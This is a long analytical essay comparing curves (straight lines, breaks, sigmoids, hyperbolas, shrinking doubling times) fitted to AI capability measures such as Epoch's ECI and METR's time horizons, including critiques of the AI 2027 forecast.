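This imitates a forecaster who updates the forecast after every release. A curve whose bend comes from noise predicts badly, because its errors grow the further it is extrapolated.

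### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

In April 2026 Epoch AI ran this test on four measures of capability. The first was the ECI, which Epoch extended back to a GPT-3.5 model from March 2022, and the second was the natural logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. The third was a mathematics index that Epoch built from individual answers on several tests, from school competition problems to FrontierMath, and the fourth came from WeirdML. Epoch calculated the last two in much the same way as the ECI.

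It fitted eight curves to each measure, with t in years since the first observation. The last column of the table shows what each curve means for METR's measure, where y is the logarithm of the horizon.

| Curve | Formula | Growth of the horizon in hours |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | a + bt | exponential |
| Reasoning split | separate lines for reasoning and other models | exponential, with a jump and a new rate |
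| Line with at most one break | one or two slopes, chosen by a statistical criterion | exponential, perhaps with a new rate |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c·ln t) | slightly superexponential |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | superexponential, no pole |
| Power law | a + b(t + t0)^p, with p above 1 | superexponential, no pole |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | double exponential, no pole |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t0 − t) | infinite at t0 |

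The hyperbola in this test has its pole in the logarithm of the horizon. Epoch did not include the milder kind that the 2025 forum post fitted to the hours themselves, which on this scale would be a − q·ln(tp − t). A bad score for the tested hyperbola would therefore be only indirect evidence against the milder one.

Epoch chose the starting windows so that every curve had at least four or five data points. The windows ended in January 2024 for METR's horizons, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for the mathematics index and January 2025 for WeirdML. After each fit, Epoch calculated the root mean square error (the square root of the average squared miss) for the next observation and for all observations within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It chose the six-month error as its main measure before comparing the curves. A much shorter forecast period would barely distinguish them, and a longer one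 would leave too few later models to score.

Separate lines for reasoning and other models gave the best forecasts on the ECI, METR's horizons and the mathematics index. On these three measures, reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several of the accelerating curves also did well on each measure, and Epoch concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate. On WeirdML, a single straight line gave the best forecasts.

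WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers have not aimed their recent training at such conditions. If so, the speed-up depends on the kind of work. Alternatively, progress on WeirdML may also have sped up but gone undetected because there was only a year of results from before the reasoning models.

### How firm the ranking is

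Epoch checked whether any single model determined which curve ranked first. It dropped each observation in turn (or, for daily data, each block of 10% of the record) and ranked the curves again. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials joined a set of best-performing curves. Epoch describes this as an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test. It also repeated the analysis with four ways of preparing the data, because the choice of models can by itself create a bend in the trend. One version used only record-setting models, and another used the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The broad conclusions held in all four.

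Neither check adds observations. A forecast made in June 2025 and another made in July 2025 are scored on many of the same models, so their errors are largely the same. The time from the start of 2024 to April 2026 contains only four or five six-month periods that don't overlap, and the ranking depends on those.

The three measures that agree are not independent either. Epoch AI lists 59 benchmarks in the ECI, including MATH Level 5, FrontierMath and a practice olympiad paper, all of which also count towards the mathematics index. The ECI also includes several coding benchmarks, so it overlaps with METR's tasks. The forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that the acceleration of 2024 in both the ECI and the time horizon could be a shared artefact of measurement, because people design benchmarks with current models in mind. That is hard to rule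 out, but the artefact would have to affect both a set of timed software tasks and a broad index of exams in the same year.

Hindsight is a more serious problem. Each curve is fitted without the later scores, but the people who chose the curves had already seen them. When Epoch added a split between reasoning and other models to the list, it had already published an analysis showing a speed-up in 2024. Nobody could have fitted the second line, for reasoning models, in June 2024, when the first ECI window closed, because OpenAI released the first reasoning models that September. In the later windows, the split's two lines did successfully forecast the models that followed. But the split doesn't help predict the next break, and a forecaster in 2024 who knew only the earlier data would have missed this one.

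### Four curves through METR's task results

Jonas Moss, in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, used a different method and found the curves even harder to tell apart. METR estimates the horizons first and then the trend, while Moss estimated both together in a Bayesian model of the individual task results. In this Bayesian model, an AI model's chance of success depends on its ability and the task's difficulty. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time the task takes humans, with a random amount added for each task. Ability follows a curve over time, with a random amount added for each AI model because models released on the same day are not equally good.

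The random part of difficulty was large. A task one standard deviation harder than usual for its length is as hard as a typical task 4.7 times as long. Because tasks vary so much, only a big difference in ability shows up clearly in the results.

Moss fitted four shapes of ability curve to METR's TH1.1 data up to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The dates below are averages, with 95% intervals in brackets.

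| Ability over time | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

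The 125-year mark comes from the forecasting group AI Futures, which associates it with an AI system that can automate coding. Moss's months are probably calendar months of about 720 hours. The linear curve doubles every 4.3 months and reaches a one-month horizon in September 2028, so with calendar months the horizon at the end of 2025 would be about three and a half hours, which is plausible. With METR's month of 167 working hours, it would be less than an hour. Under METR's definition, the linear curve would reach one month about nine months earlier, in December 2027, the same month as the exponential that the critic refitted in 2025.

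All four curves assigned almost the same probabilities to the results, and each had a Brier score (the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome) of 0.067. Moss also estimated how well each curve would predict results left out of the fit, and again found only small differences. This comparison is less like Epoch's test than it seems, because when a model's result on a single task is left out, its results on the other tasks still show how able it is, and the curve over time hardly affects the prediction. Testing the curve requires leaving out the newest models entirely.

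The results therefore show only that METR's data up to 2025 contain little to separate the four curves, not that the curves would forecast equally well. One of the four is the saturating curve, whose forecasts are very different from the others'. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) even fitted METR's data with a sigmoid whose midpoint has already passed.

Moss's fifth curve was the one with a pole, a date at which the curve goes to infinity. The estimate of that date hardly moved from the range assumed before the fit (the prior), so any date the fit produced would have been that assumption restated. The AI coding assistants Codex and Claude Code chose the priors, according to Moss, who thought them reasonable enough.

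Thomas Kwa, first author on METR's original paper, replied that the record goes back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that some of these shapes would probably fit the early years badly. He guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. When Moss refitted all four curves to the full data, the differences in fit became smaller, even though curves that agree over two years can be far apart over six. The models before Claude 3.5 Sonnet created a visible kink in the data, which was hard to fit with a single smooth curve of any shape. Moss thought it better to leave the early models out.

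The replies also disputed Moss's claim about 80% horizons, which he put roughly ten times lower than METR did. Among randomly chosen tasks of a given length, the unusually hard ones lower the success rate by more than the easy ones raise it. Kwa answered that METR's curve already reflects this mixture of easy and hard tasks, and Moss accepted that he had misdescribed METR's method. Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built a similar Bayesian model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. Barry suspected that Moss had counted errors in the estimated human times as differences in difficulty.

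This dispute shifts the growth curve but doesn't change its shape. Under Moss's stricter definition, the quadratic reaches a one-month horizon at 80% reliability in January 2029 instead of February 2028, and the linear curve does so in October 2030 instead of February 2029. In its March 2026 note on modelling choices, METR had likewise thought it fairly unlikely that Bayesian models would move its horizons outside the published intervals.

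### When the trend broke

Moss did not fit a line with a break to the full record because the calculations took too long. A data science student later did so, and also allowed for errors in the human times. The best break fell in early 2024, and ability rose more than seven times as fast after it. The student then combined forecasts from the broken and unbroken lines, and the mix that predicted best gave the broken line 64% of the weight. Since the two lines fitted almost equally well, the student called this a lean towards a break, not a clear win.

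A break in early 2024 is hard to attribute to reasoning models, because the first of them appeared at least six months later. The forum post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* makes the same objection. Its fit puts the change in METR's trend in February or March 2024, and several models without reasoning training lie on the faster trend line.

Other analyses date the break differently. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the break in the ECI in April 2024 and finds that growth was 90% faster afterwards. For METR's horizons, it finds a smaller acceleration of 40%, in October 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the ECI grew by about 8 points a year before the break and about 15 after it, but warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. Even for METR's horizons alone, estimates of the break differ by about eight months.

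The individual ECI scores point to early 2024 as well. These are the values that Epoch AI used in September 2026 for models without reasoning training:

| Model | Released | ECI (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 (120.8 to 130.1) |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 (122.1 to 128.9) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 (anchor) |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 (134.9 to 139.4) |

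The best score among these models barely rose in the first year, then rose 11 points in the second. Epoch's straight-line fit of 6 points a year averages over this difference. The intervals are wide enough to make the difference less clear, but probably not wide enough to account for all of it.

Epoch concedes that its two groups are not cleanly separated. Around the same time, developers began to use more computing power to answer each question and to rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for its successes. The label "reasoning model" may simply refer to the products that combined these changes.

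The case for a hyperbola depends less on the exact cause of the change than on what happened next. If non-reasoning models were already speeding up in 2024, the change was less abrupt than two separate lines suggest, and for a while it would have looked like the start of a smooth upward bend. That bend would continue if growth were hyperbolic, whereas after a break progress would settle at the new rate.

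### The straight line in 2026

Epoch's April study used data from before several major releases of that year, so those models provide a new test of it. In September, Epoch AI fitted a new line to the 13 reasoning models that had set records by then and found a rise of 14 points a year. This line starts in September 2024, nearly 5 points above the line for other models, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the older rate.

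Two of the 13 models used to fit the new line came out after the April study, however, so the line is not a pure forecast for them. The last column of the table corrects for this by using a straight line fitted to only the 11 record-setters up to GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026. That line rises by 13.4 points a year.

| Model | Released in 2026 | ECI | Epoch's line | Line fitted up to March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
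| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 161.7 | 160.1 | 159.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 162.5 | 162.0 | 161.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 161.1 | 163.1 | 162.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 161.6 | 163.7 | 162.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 166 | 165.3 | 164.3 |

Astra's score comes from Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. All three record-setting models scored 1.4 to 2.3 points above the March line. The two July models did not set records, so they are weaker evidence against a line drawn through the frontier.

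Opinions about the trend could easily have swung during these months. In late April, GPT-5.5 Pro was more than two points ahead of the March line, which could have looked like progress speeding up. No release in Epoch's data beat Fable 5 for the rest of the summer. By the end of August, Epoch's line had risen to 165 while the record was still 162.5, a lag of about two months. Astra then closed that gap. From GPT-5.4 Pro to Astra, the frontier gained about 7.5 points in six months, or 15 a year.

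Even that figure is uncertain by a point or two, because Epoch keeps revising the scores. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1 in the 1 September data and 162 when Jaeho Lee reported Astra's score. If Astra's score is inflated by the same amount, the rate is 13 points a year. Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 164 in Lee's analysis to 166 in late October (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

A single index also hides differences between fields. Jaeho Lee gives Astra a record 170 on mathematics benchmarks but only 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 leads with 167. The six-point gap between Astra's scores equals about five months of progress at the current rate, so the frontier can look ahead of or behind a curve's prediction depending on which tests the index includes.

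### A hyperbola on the same scores

A good forecast from a straight line is evidence against the hyperbola only if the hyperbola would have forecast worse. The table below compares the two using Epoch's scores as of 1 September, cut off at three dates. At each cutoff, the hyperbola a + b/(t0 − t) is a least-squares fit to every record-setting model since GPT-4, and the straight line is fitted to the reasoning models alone.

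| Last model in the fit | Pole of the hyperbola | Hyperbola's forecast for Astra | Straight line's forecast for Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | mid-2027 | about 225 | 165.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026) | autumn 2030 | 171 | 164.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | autumn 2031 | 169 | 165.3 |

A straight line fitted in August 2025 to just six reasoning models would have predicted Astra's score of 166 to within a point, 13 months in advance. The hyperbola fitted at the same time missed by almost 60 points, because the jump at the end of 2024 made the curve bend steeply upward.

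Seven more months of data moved its pole back by more than three years, and the next three months moved it by about another year, the pattern a break in the trend produces. None of these dates is precise. With the data up to March, any pole between late 2028 and late 2032 fits nearly equally well, with a typical error of 2.5 to 2.7 points.

The hyperbola's forecasts improved as its pole moved later, and some of its shorter-range forecasts were good. The March version predicted 162.2 for GPT-5.5 Pro, closer to the actual 161.7 than the straight line's 159.4. It then overshot Fable 5 by 2.6 points and Astra by 5. Epoch's 90% interval for a record-setting model in early September was 162 to 171. The June hyperbola's forecast of 169 is well inside that interval, so Astra alone is only modest evidence for the straight line over the latest hyperbola.

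This comparison also favours the line in two ways. It uses scores that Epoch revised in 2026, which a forecaster in August 2025 didn't have, and it assumes the forecaster knew to fit reasoning models separately. Fitting the hyperbola only to reasoning models removes the second advantage. Up to March 2026 their scores show no upward bend, so the best-fitting hyperbola is the straight line, with its pole at infinity. Including GPT-5.5 Pro and Fable 5 produces a slight upward bend, about as large as its standard error. This would put the pole around 2036, but the bend depends on those two models, and the next two could remove it.

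The public record since late 2024 is thus close to a straight line on Epoch's scale, which means task length is growing exponentially if about five points still correspond to one doubling. The record covers only models that Epoch could test. thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found a faster recent pace at Anthropic when it counted the company's internal models.

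## The case that progress is already flattening

A straight line on Epoch's scale shows no sign of a pole or a ceiling. In February 2026, however, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's time horizon was already approaching a ceiling. They fitted the horizons with a sigmoid and found that growth had been fastest in June 2025 and had slowed since.

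### A ceiling of three and a half hours

Their curve is

h = γ·σ(δ1·d + δ2)

where h is the 50% horizon, d is the model's release date and σ is the logistic function. The constant γ is the ceiling. At the turning point, where a sigmoid stops speeding up and starts to slow down, the horizon is at half of γ. Ge and colleagues chose the three constants that gave the smallest squared errors for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The turning point came out at 6 June 2025.

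The paper does not state the ceiling. Fitting the same formula to METR's original values gives a ceiling of about 205 minutes (3.4 hours) and reproduces the published turning point and error.

METR had also tried a sigmoid and found a turning point far in the future. Part of the disagreement probably comes from the scale on which errors are measured, which also caused a mistake in the 2025 forum post. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, whereas Ge and colleagues minimised errors in minutes, which gives the longest horizons nearly all the weight. Their curve puts GPT-4's horizon at about 20 seconds. METR's estimate at the time was 5.4 minutes, but an error of five minutes has little effect on their fit.

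The sigmoid typically missed by about 5 minutes, and METR's exponential by 18. The paper acknowledges that this comparison is unfair, because METR's curve wasn't meant to minimise errors in minutes. In August 2025, a critic refitted the exponential to time horizons measured in hours, and it missed the models up to GPT-5 by only 5 or 6 minutes. Only one of the 15 models, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, is newer than GPT-5. It fell well short of the refitted exponential, and it therefore provides most of the evidence for a bend.

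Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after that release and is not among the 15. Before the paper appeared, METR had already published a 4.8-hour horizon for Opus 4.5, well above the sigmoid's ceiling. With Opus 4.5 as the last point, the horizon would have grown by more minutes per month after GPT-5 than before it, and the bend would have disappeared.

### Two technologies that each level off

Ge and colleagues also offered a reason to expect a slowdown. They treat reasoning as a separate technology that multiplies what the underlying language model can do:

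h = γ1·b(d)·(1 + γ2·r(d))

Here b is the base capability and r the contribution of reasoning, which is zero for models without it. Each follows its own sigmoid. In their account, base models first improved exponentially as developers added data and computing power, then levelled off as this became too expensive. Reasoning took over at about that time, so the total kept growing. When the model is fitted to METR's task results, the turning points are 21 November 2024 for base capability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning.

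The data can hardly separate improvements in the base model from improvements in reasoning, because nearly all the record-setting models after November 2024 are reasoning models. Ge and colleagues say the assumption that the two multiply still needs a good deal of work to validate.

They also prove a theorem about a simplified version, in which capability is the product of k sigmoids:

f(x) = σ(x − α)·σ(x − 2α)· ... ·σ(x − kα)

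The turning points are α apart, with α at least 2. Each sigmoid is almost exactly an exponential with a growth rate of 1 well before its turning point, and almost constant well after it. The growth rate of the product is therefore roughly the number of technologies that have not yet reached their turning points.

- Before time 0, f grows like e^(kx).
- Between the first and last turning points, f is roughly exp(−(α/2)·(k − x/α)²), which has a growth rate of k − x/α.
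- After the last turning point, f stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling itself.

In the simplified model with three technologies, the growth rate falls from 3 to 2, then to 1, then to 0. It never rises, so this model cannot produce a speed-up like the one in 2024. The fitted model can, because the factor 1 + γ2·r(d) stays close to 1 until reasoning starts to matter. The theorem yields a plateau because it assumes a fixed number of technologies. It proves that growth ends if no new technology arrives, but it doesn't establish whether one will.

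### What happened next

The table compares the sigmoid with METR's later measurements. It also includes an exponential that starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59-minute time horizon and doubles every 212 days, the rate in METR's original paper.

| Model | Date | Sigmoid | Exponential, 212 days | METR's 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | released 5 February 2026 | 3.0 hours | 3.0 hours | 12 hours |
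| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | added 8 May 2026 | 3.2 hours | 4.1 hours | at least 16 hours |

METR measured Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview with its newer task suite, which had raised its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon by 55%. Raising the whole sigmoid by 55% gives 4.6 hours for Opus 4.6, still below METR's wide interval, which starts at 5.3 hours. The sigmoid's ceiling rises to 5.3 hours, a third of METR's estimate for Mythos Preview.

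The old exponential was also too low, by about as much. Ge and colleagues were right to doubt that the seven-month doubling time would continue, but growth was faster than that, not slower.

Their two-part model stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so its estimates must have been far too low for these models as well. It also limits growth from its second turning point onwards, when reasoning and the base model can each at most double the horizon, for a total gain of less than fourfold. If the curve stood at four or five hours in June 2026, it could never pass 20 hours. The press reported a horizon of a working week for GPT-6 Astra, which is about twice that limit.

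Ge and colleagues say they wanted to expose the fragility of exponential forecasts, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own, and they call continued exponential growth plausible. The version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, repeats this aim and calls for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts. The new measurements support the point about fragility, since a curve that typically missed by five minutes on past models was wrong by a factor of four on a model released the same week as the paper. They do not support the claim in the ICML version's title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

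### Slowdowns predicted too early

Scott Alexander replied in May 2026 with *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He accepts that every exponential must eventually level off, but objects that this will not necessarily happen at the moment someone analyses the data.

He gives two other examples of forecasters who expected a bend too soon. In countries with falling birth rates, the United Nations has repeatedly projected that the decline was about to slow, but the rates have kept falling at much the same pace. The World Energy Outlook has kept predicting, after each strong year, that solar installations would level off. Alexander picked these cases because the forecasts failed. World population is an example of a trend that did bend, since its growth rate turned down within a decade of the 1960 forecast of a pole.

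He thinks the best way to predict when a trend will bend is to understand the process behind it. Forecasters can estimate the size of an epidemic, for example, from how fast it spreads and how many people can still catch it. Where nobody understands the process well enough, he uses Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long again as it has lasted already. In the version he uses, a trend that is a years old has a probability of a/(a + s) of surviving another s years. Counted from 2019, AI's rapid progress is seven years old, so it has an even chance of lasting another seven years and a 22% chance of ending within two.

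The answer depends heavily on the starting date. Alexander's own rule dates a trend from its last change, and most analyses find that the slope changed in 2024. By that count, the current trend was only about two years old when he wrote, and the chance of another change within two years was about even. That change could be a speed-up as easily as a slowdown. Lindy's law therefore gives little reason to expect the present rate, as opposed to progress in general, to last into the 2030s.

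In the forum discussion *All exponentials are eventually s curves*, one participant argued that modelling the bend in the curve helps only if there is a principled reason to put the limit in a particular place, and that many, perhaps most, attempts to predict when such a bend will come are far off. Someone replied that the bend should be included anyway because everyone knows it will come.

### Why early data say so little about the ceiling

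The difficulty is the same as with a hyperbola's pole. Let E be the exponential that a sigmoid follows at the start, and L the ceiling. The sigmoid is then

H = E/(1 + E/L)

and a little algebra gives

1 − H/E = H/L

The percentage by which the sigmoid falls short of the exponential equals the percentage of the ceiling it has reached. At 5% of the ceiling, the shortfall is 5%. The gap reaches a factor of two, the size of a typical error in METR's recent horizons, only at the turning point, halfway to the ceiling. As with the pole, fitting a slightly different exponential makes even that gap smaller.

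The ceiling is estimated by dividing the present horizon by this small, uncertain shortfall. Suppose the horizon is 3 hours and the estimated shortfall is 20%, give or take 20 points. The best guess for the ceiling is then 15 hours, but it could be as low as 7.5, and the estimate has no upper limit because the shortfall could be zero. The forum post *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* makes the same point about the dampening term in the growth equation, which sets the ceiling but may be invisible in the early data. This is also why Moss's saturating curve could fit METR's task results as well as curves without a ceiling.

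Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, found that sigmoids often fit past data very well but tend to forecast poorly unless the data run from before the turning point to after it. Forecasts can fail even when the data do come from a sigmoid. Crozier, in *Forecasting s-curves is hard*, generated noisy points from a known sigmoid and refitted the curve as points were added. The fit was very bad during the exponential phase and still wrong in the nearly straight middle section, with more than 40 points. It settled on the right curve only when the data began to level off.

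Ge and colleagues believed their data already extended past the turning point, but only three of their models came after it. Over such a short stretch, a difference between two companies' models can look like a ceiling on capability.

### When one S-curve follows another

A trend can continue after the technology behind it reaches its limit. Alexander's example is the airspeed record, which rose through three or four generations of aircraft engines. Each generation improved until it neared its limit and a better one replaced it. The record stopped rising at about 3,500 km/h, in his account because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation.

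Suppose a new AI technology arrives every year, and each one eventually multiplies the time horizon by eight, following an S-curve on a logarithmic chart. Eight is three doublings, so the horizon doubles every four months on average. If each technology takes a year to go from 10% to 90% of its effect, the total stays within 7% of an exact exponential, which is too close for any existing measurement to reveal the separate waves.

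The same mechanism can produce faster growth. If each wave multiplies the horizon by more than the last, growth is superexponential. If the multiple stays at eight but each wave takes half as long as the one before, the horizon grows eightfold whenever the time left before the pole halves, which is a hyperbola with q = 3. A pole then requires an endless supply of new technologies at ever shorter intervals, and two waves, base models and reasoning, are little evidence for that.

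The next table shows what happens if the supply runs out. It starts halfway through the latest wave, with a horizon of 16 hours.

| Months later | Next technology arrives | Next technology does not arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 3 | 29 hours | 27 hours |
| 6 | 45 hours | 38 hours |
| 9 | 71 hours | 43 hours |
| 12 | 128 hours | 45 hours |

After six months the gap is about 20%, which is too small to notice. After a year it is nearly a factor of three, and the horizon has almost stopped growing. Even with a steady flow of new models, a missing wave would take most of a year to become clear, so a quiet summer like that of 2026 is too short to show it.

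A slowdown in a single series can also be misleading. A commenter on the forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* saw three phases in METR's 80% horizons: stagnation after GPT-4, a steep rise as developers scaled up reinforcement learning, and a return to the earlier slope after o3. The commenter expected slower progress from then on because reinforcement learning had begun to use a significant share of computing power. The best 80% horizon did rise only from 25 to 32 minutes between August and November 2025, a doubling time of more than nine months. But the 50% horizon soon jumped, and Epoch's index kept rising at about its old rate through September 2026.

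Evidence of a missing wave would be convincing if, for a year or so, new models from several developers fell further and further below the trend on both METR's and Epoch's measures, with tasks hard enough to register further progress. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR's original chart ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026, and *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* raises the possibility that the time horizon will at some point not be worth maintaining in its original form. Many of the replacements under study would not measure capability in human hours. If the series changes units just as a wave ends, it could be hard to distinguish a real flattening from an effect of the new units.

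## Shrinking doubling times and unlimited time horizons

If new AI technologies stopped arriving, the time horizon would level off at some finite task length. Daniel Kokotajlo of the forecasting group AI Futures argues instead that the horizon must become infinite at some date, because an AI system as good as people at tasks of every length would have no longest task. AI 2027, the scenario his group published in April 2025, gave substantial weight to a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date because each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before.

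### Why the horizon might have to become infinite

Kokotajlo made the argument soon after METR published its exponential trend. Suppose an AI can reliably do tasks that take people ten years. If its time horizon doubles every six months, it would need two more years of progress to manage tasks that take 160 years. He found this implausible and thought the AI would jump ahead at some point instead.

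In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), he also spelled out the definition that the argument needs. It has three steps:

1. A model's horizon is the task length below which you are better off using the model, and above which you are better off hiring a person.
2. One day an AI system will outperform people at coding tasks of every length.
3. That system has no finite horizon, but an exponential is finite on every date, so growth must at some point be faster than exponential and reach infinity.

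The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but it doesn't establish when the time horizon would become infinite or what curve it would follow. Kokotajlo accepts that the horizon could jump suddenly to infinity rather than rise smoothly towards it. In that case, growth before the jump could be perfectly exponential, with no warning in the data.

Unlike the definition in step 1, METR's own requires a fixed success rate, usually 50%, and people also succeed less often on longer tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, the post that calculated a horizon of 444 billion minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, reports that the people METR timed succeed on half of tasks that take 98 minutes and on 22% of those that take 16 hours, according to METR's fitted curve. Extrapolating the curve to tasks of a month gives about 3%. An AI as reliable as these people at every task length would therefore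 have a 50% horizon of only 98 minutes, which GPT-5 had already passed with 137 minutes.

METR considers these people a weak baseline because they had too little incentive to finish long tasks. Better-motivated people would have a longer 50% horizon. But if their success rate still fell towards zero as tasks got longer, their horizon would be finite, and so would that of an AI that only matched them. AI 2027's write-up acknowledged that horizons under METR's definition might never become infinite but could still become extremely long.

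*AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* traces the disagreement to two abilities that the time horizon combines: solving hard problems and working consistently. To see how consistency limits the horizon, suppose a model has a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour of work, which gives it an even chance of finishing a 69-hour task. Reducing the error rate to 0.1% raises the horizon to 693 hours, and only a rate of zero makes it infinite. The post predicts that growth will stay exponential if random errors are the main limit. If problem-solving is the main limit, it predicts superexponential growth until random errors take over.

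It is also unclear what a very long horizon would mean. In the discussion of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Thomas Kwa asked whether an AI with a three-year horizon would need as much feedback from a manager as a human employee, or less. Another reader of the group's work pointed out that a software engineer's career lasts about 40 years, so a longer but still finite horizon would exceed what any individual can do. An exponential that starts at one working week and doubles every four months reaches a 40-year horizon in under four years.

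### AI 2027's shrinking doublings

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) supplied the dates behind AI 2027. It forecasts when an AI company will have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two methods extrapolates METR's 80% horizon until it is long enough for such a system. The extrapolation starts in March 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months.

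Lifland gave a 45% probability to constant doubling times, 45% to each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before, and 10% to each taking 10% more. Jurkovic's probabilities were 50%, 40% and 10%. Both also allowed for AI speeding up AI research, which shortened the doubling times even in the constant option, which they called exponential.

They had two main reasons for the shrinking option. METR's doubling time had been about 3.5 months since 2024, compared with seven months over the whole record. They also thought that, at least for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks was a smaller step in difficulty than going from one day to two. A reader of *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* similarly suggested that someone who works on a complex codebase for a long time can keep many of its details in mind at once.

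If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the doublings take 4.5 months, 4.05 months, 3.65 months and so on. This infinite series adds up to 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, which puts the pole in December 2028. In general, if the first doubling takes D months and each later one is shorter than the last by a fraction s, the pole is D/s months away.

This curve is a hyperbola, because every doubling uses up the same fraction of the time left before the pole. With 10% shrinkage, the horizon doubles whenever the time left falls to 90% of its previous value, so

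0.9^(−q) = 2, which gives q = ln 2/ln(1/0.9) ≈ 6.6

The next table starts from a doubling time of four months and shows how much the shrinkage matters.

| Shrinkage per doubling | q | Months to the pole | Growth after 1 year | Growth after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | exponential | no pole | 8-fold | 64-fold |
| 5% | 13.5 | 80 | 9-fold | 124-fold |
| 10% | 6.6 | 40 | 10-fold | 415-fold |
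| 15% | 4.3 | 27 | 13-fold | 18,400-fold |

After a year, the 5% and 10% curves differ by less than METR's usual measurement error, although they reach infinity more than three years apart. Their second doublings take 3.8 and 3.6 months, a difference of six days. New record-setting models arrive months apart, so no one could measure the shrinkage from a few doublings.

Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of about ten working years on tasks like METR's, while Jurkovic thought six weeks would be enough. With their doubling time of 4.5 months and no acceleration from AI research, the exponential curve reaches ten years after 73 months, and the curve with shrinking doubling times reaches it after 37. They reach six weeks after 45 and 29 months, respectively, so the choice of curve matters much more if the required horizon is long.

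### titotal's critique and the revisions

titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, went through the model's code and objected that the pole date does not depend on the starting horizon at all. One Reddit user replaced the initial 15 minutes with 15 nanoseconds, and the model still predicted a superhuman coder by 2035 in half of its runs.

This follows from the formula, since D/s does not contain the starting horizon. Lifland replied that he would have given the shrinking option a much lower probability if horizons were shorter, because the reasons for it are stronger for long tasks. His position is consistent, but it means the case for the curve depends on a judgement about long tasks that the formula doesn't include.

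titotal also objected to the fixed 10%. The recent speed-up could equally support a different accelerating curve or a faster exponential. To show this, titotal fitted METR's data with a shrinking-doubling curve and with another superexponential curve that had the same number of adjustable constants. Both fitted closely. The first had a shrinkage of 8.4% per doubling and became infinite before 2030, when the other predicted a horizon of only a few months. titotal doubted the argument about difficulty too, because AI models learn from examples and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects than of short tasks.

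Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding several mistakes. They agreed that their choice of superexponential function was "fairly arbitrary", but thought titotal's alternative less plausible than their own. They still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility. They also defended using judgement where data were lacking, arguing that a forecast had to include every important factor.

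Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025, partly in response to other feedback. In the new version, the shrinking starts immediately in only 25% of simulations and becomes more likely to start as horizons lengthen. The rate of shrinkage also varies between simulations to reflect uncertainty. The median date for a superhuman coder under the time-horizon method moved from August 2027 to February 2029. Lifland and Jurkovic attributed about 13 of those 18 months to better treatment of diminishing returns in research and about five to the new rule for when the shrinking starts. They later reported a bug that had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research on the way to a superhuman coder and had shifted a median by about nine months.

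In December 2025, AI Futures replaced the model. With Lifland's median settings, the new one predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031, about five years later than the original did with shrinking doubling times. Most of the difference came from changes to how the model handled research automation and its inputs.

Kokotajlo also ran the new model with a plain exponential and his other settings unchanged. This moved the forecast for full automation of coding from 2029 to 2034. Using the recent doubling time of about four months moved it back to 2030, so in his version the assumed pace mattered almost as much as the shape of the curve.

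### Four hours forecast, 27 minutes measured

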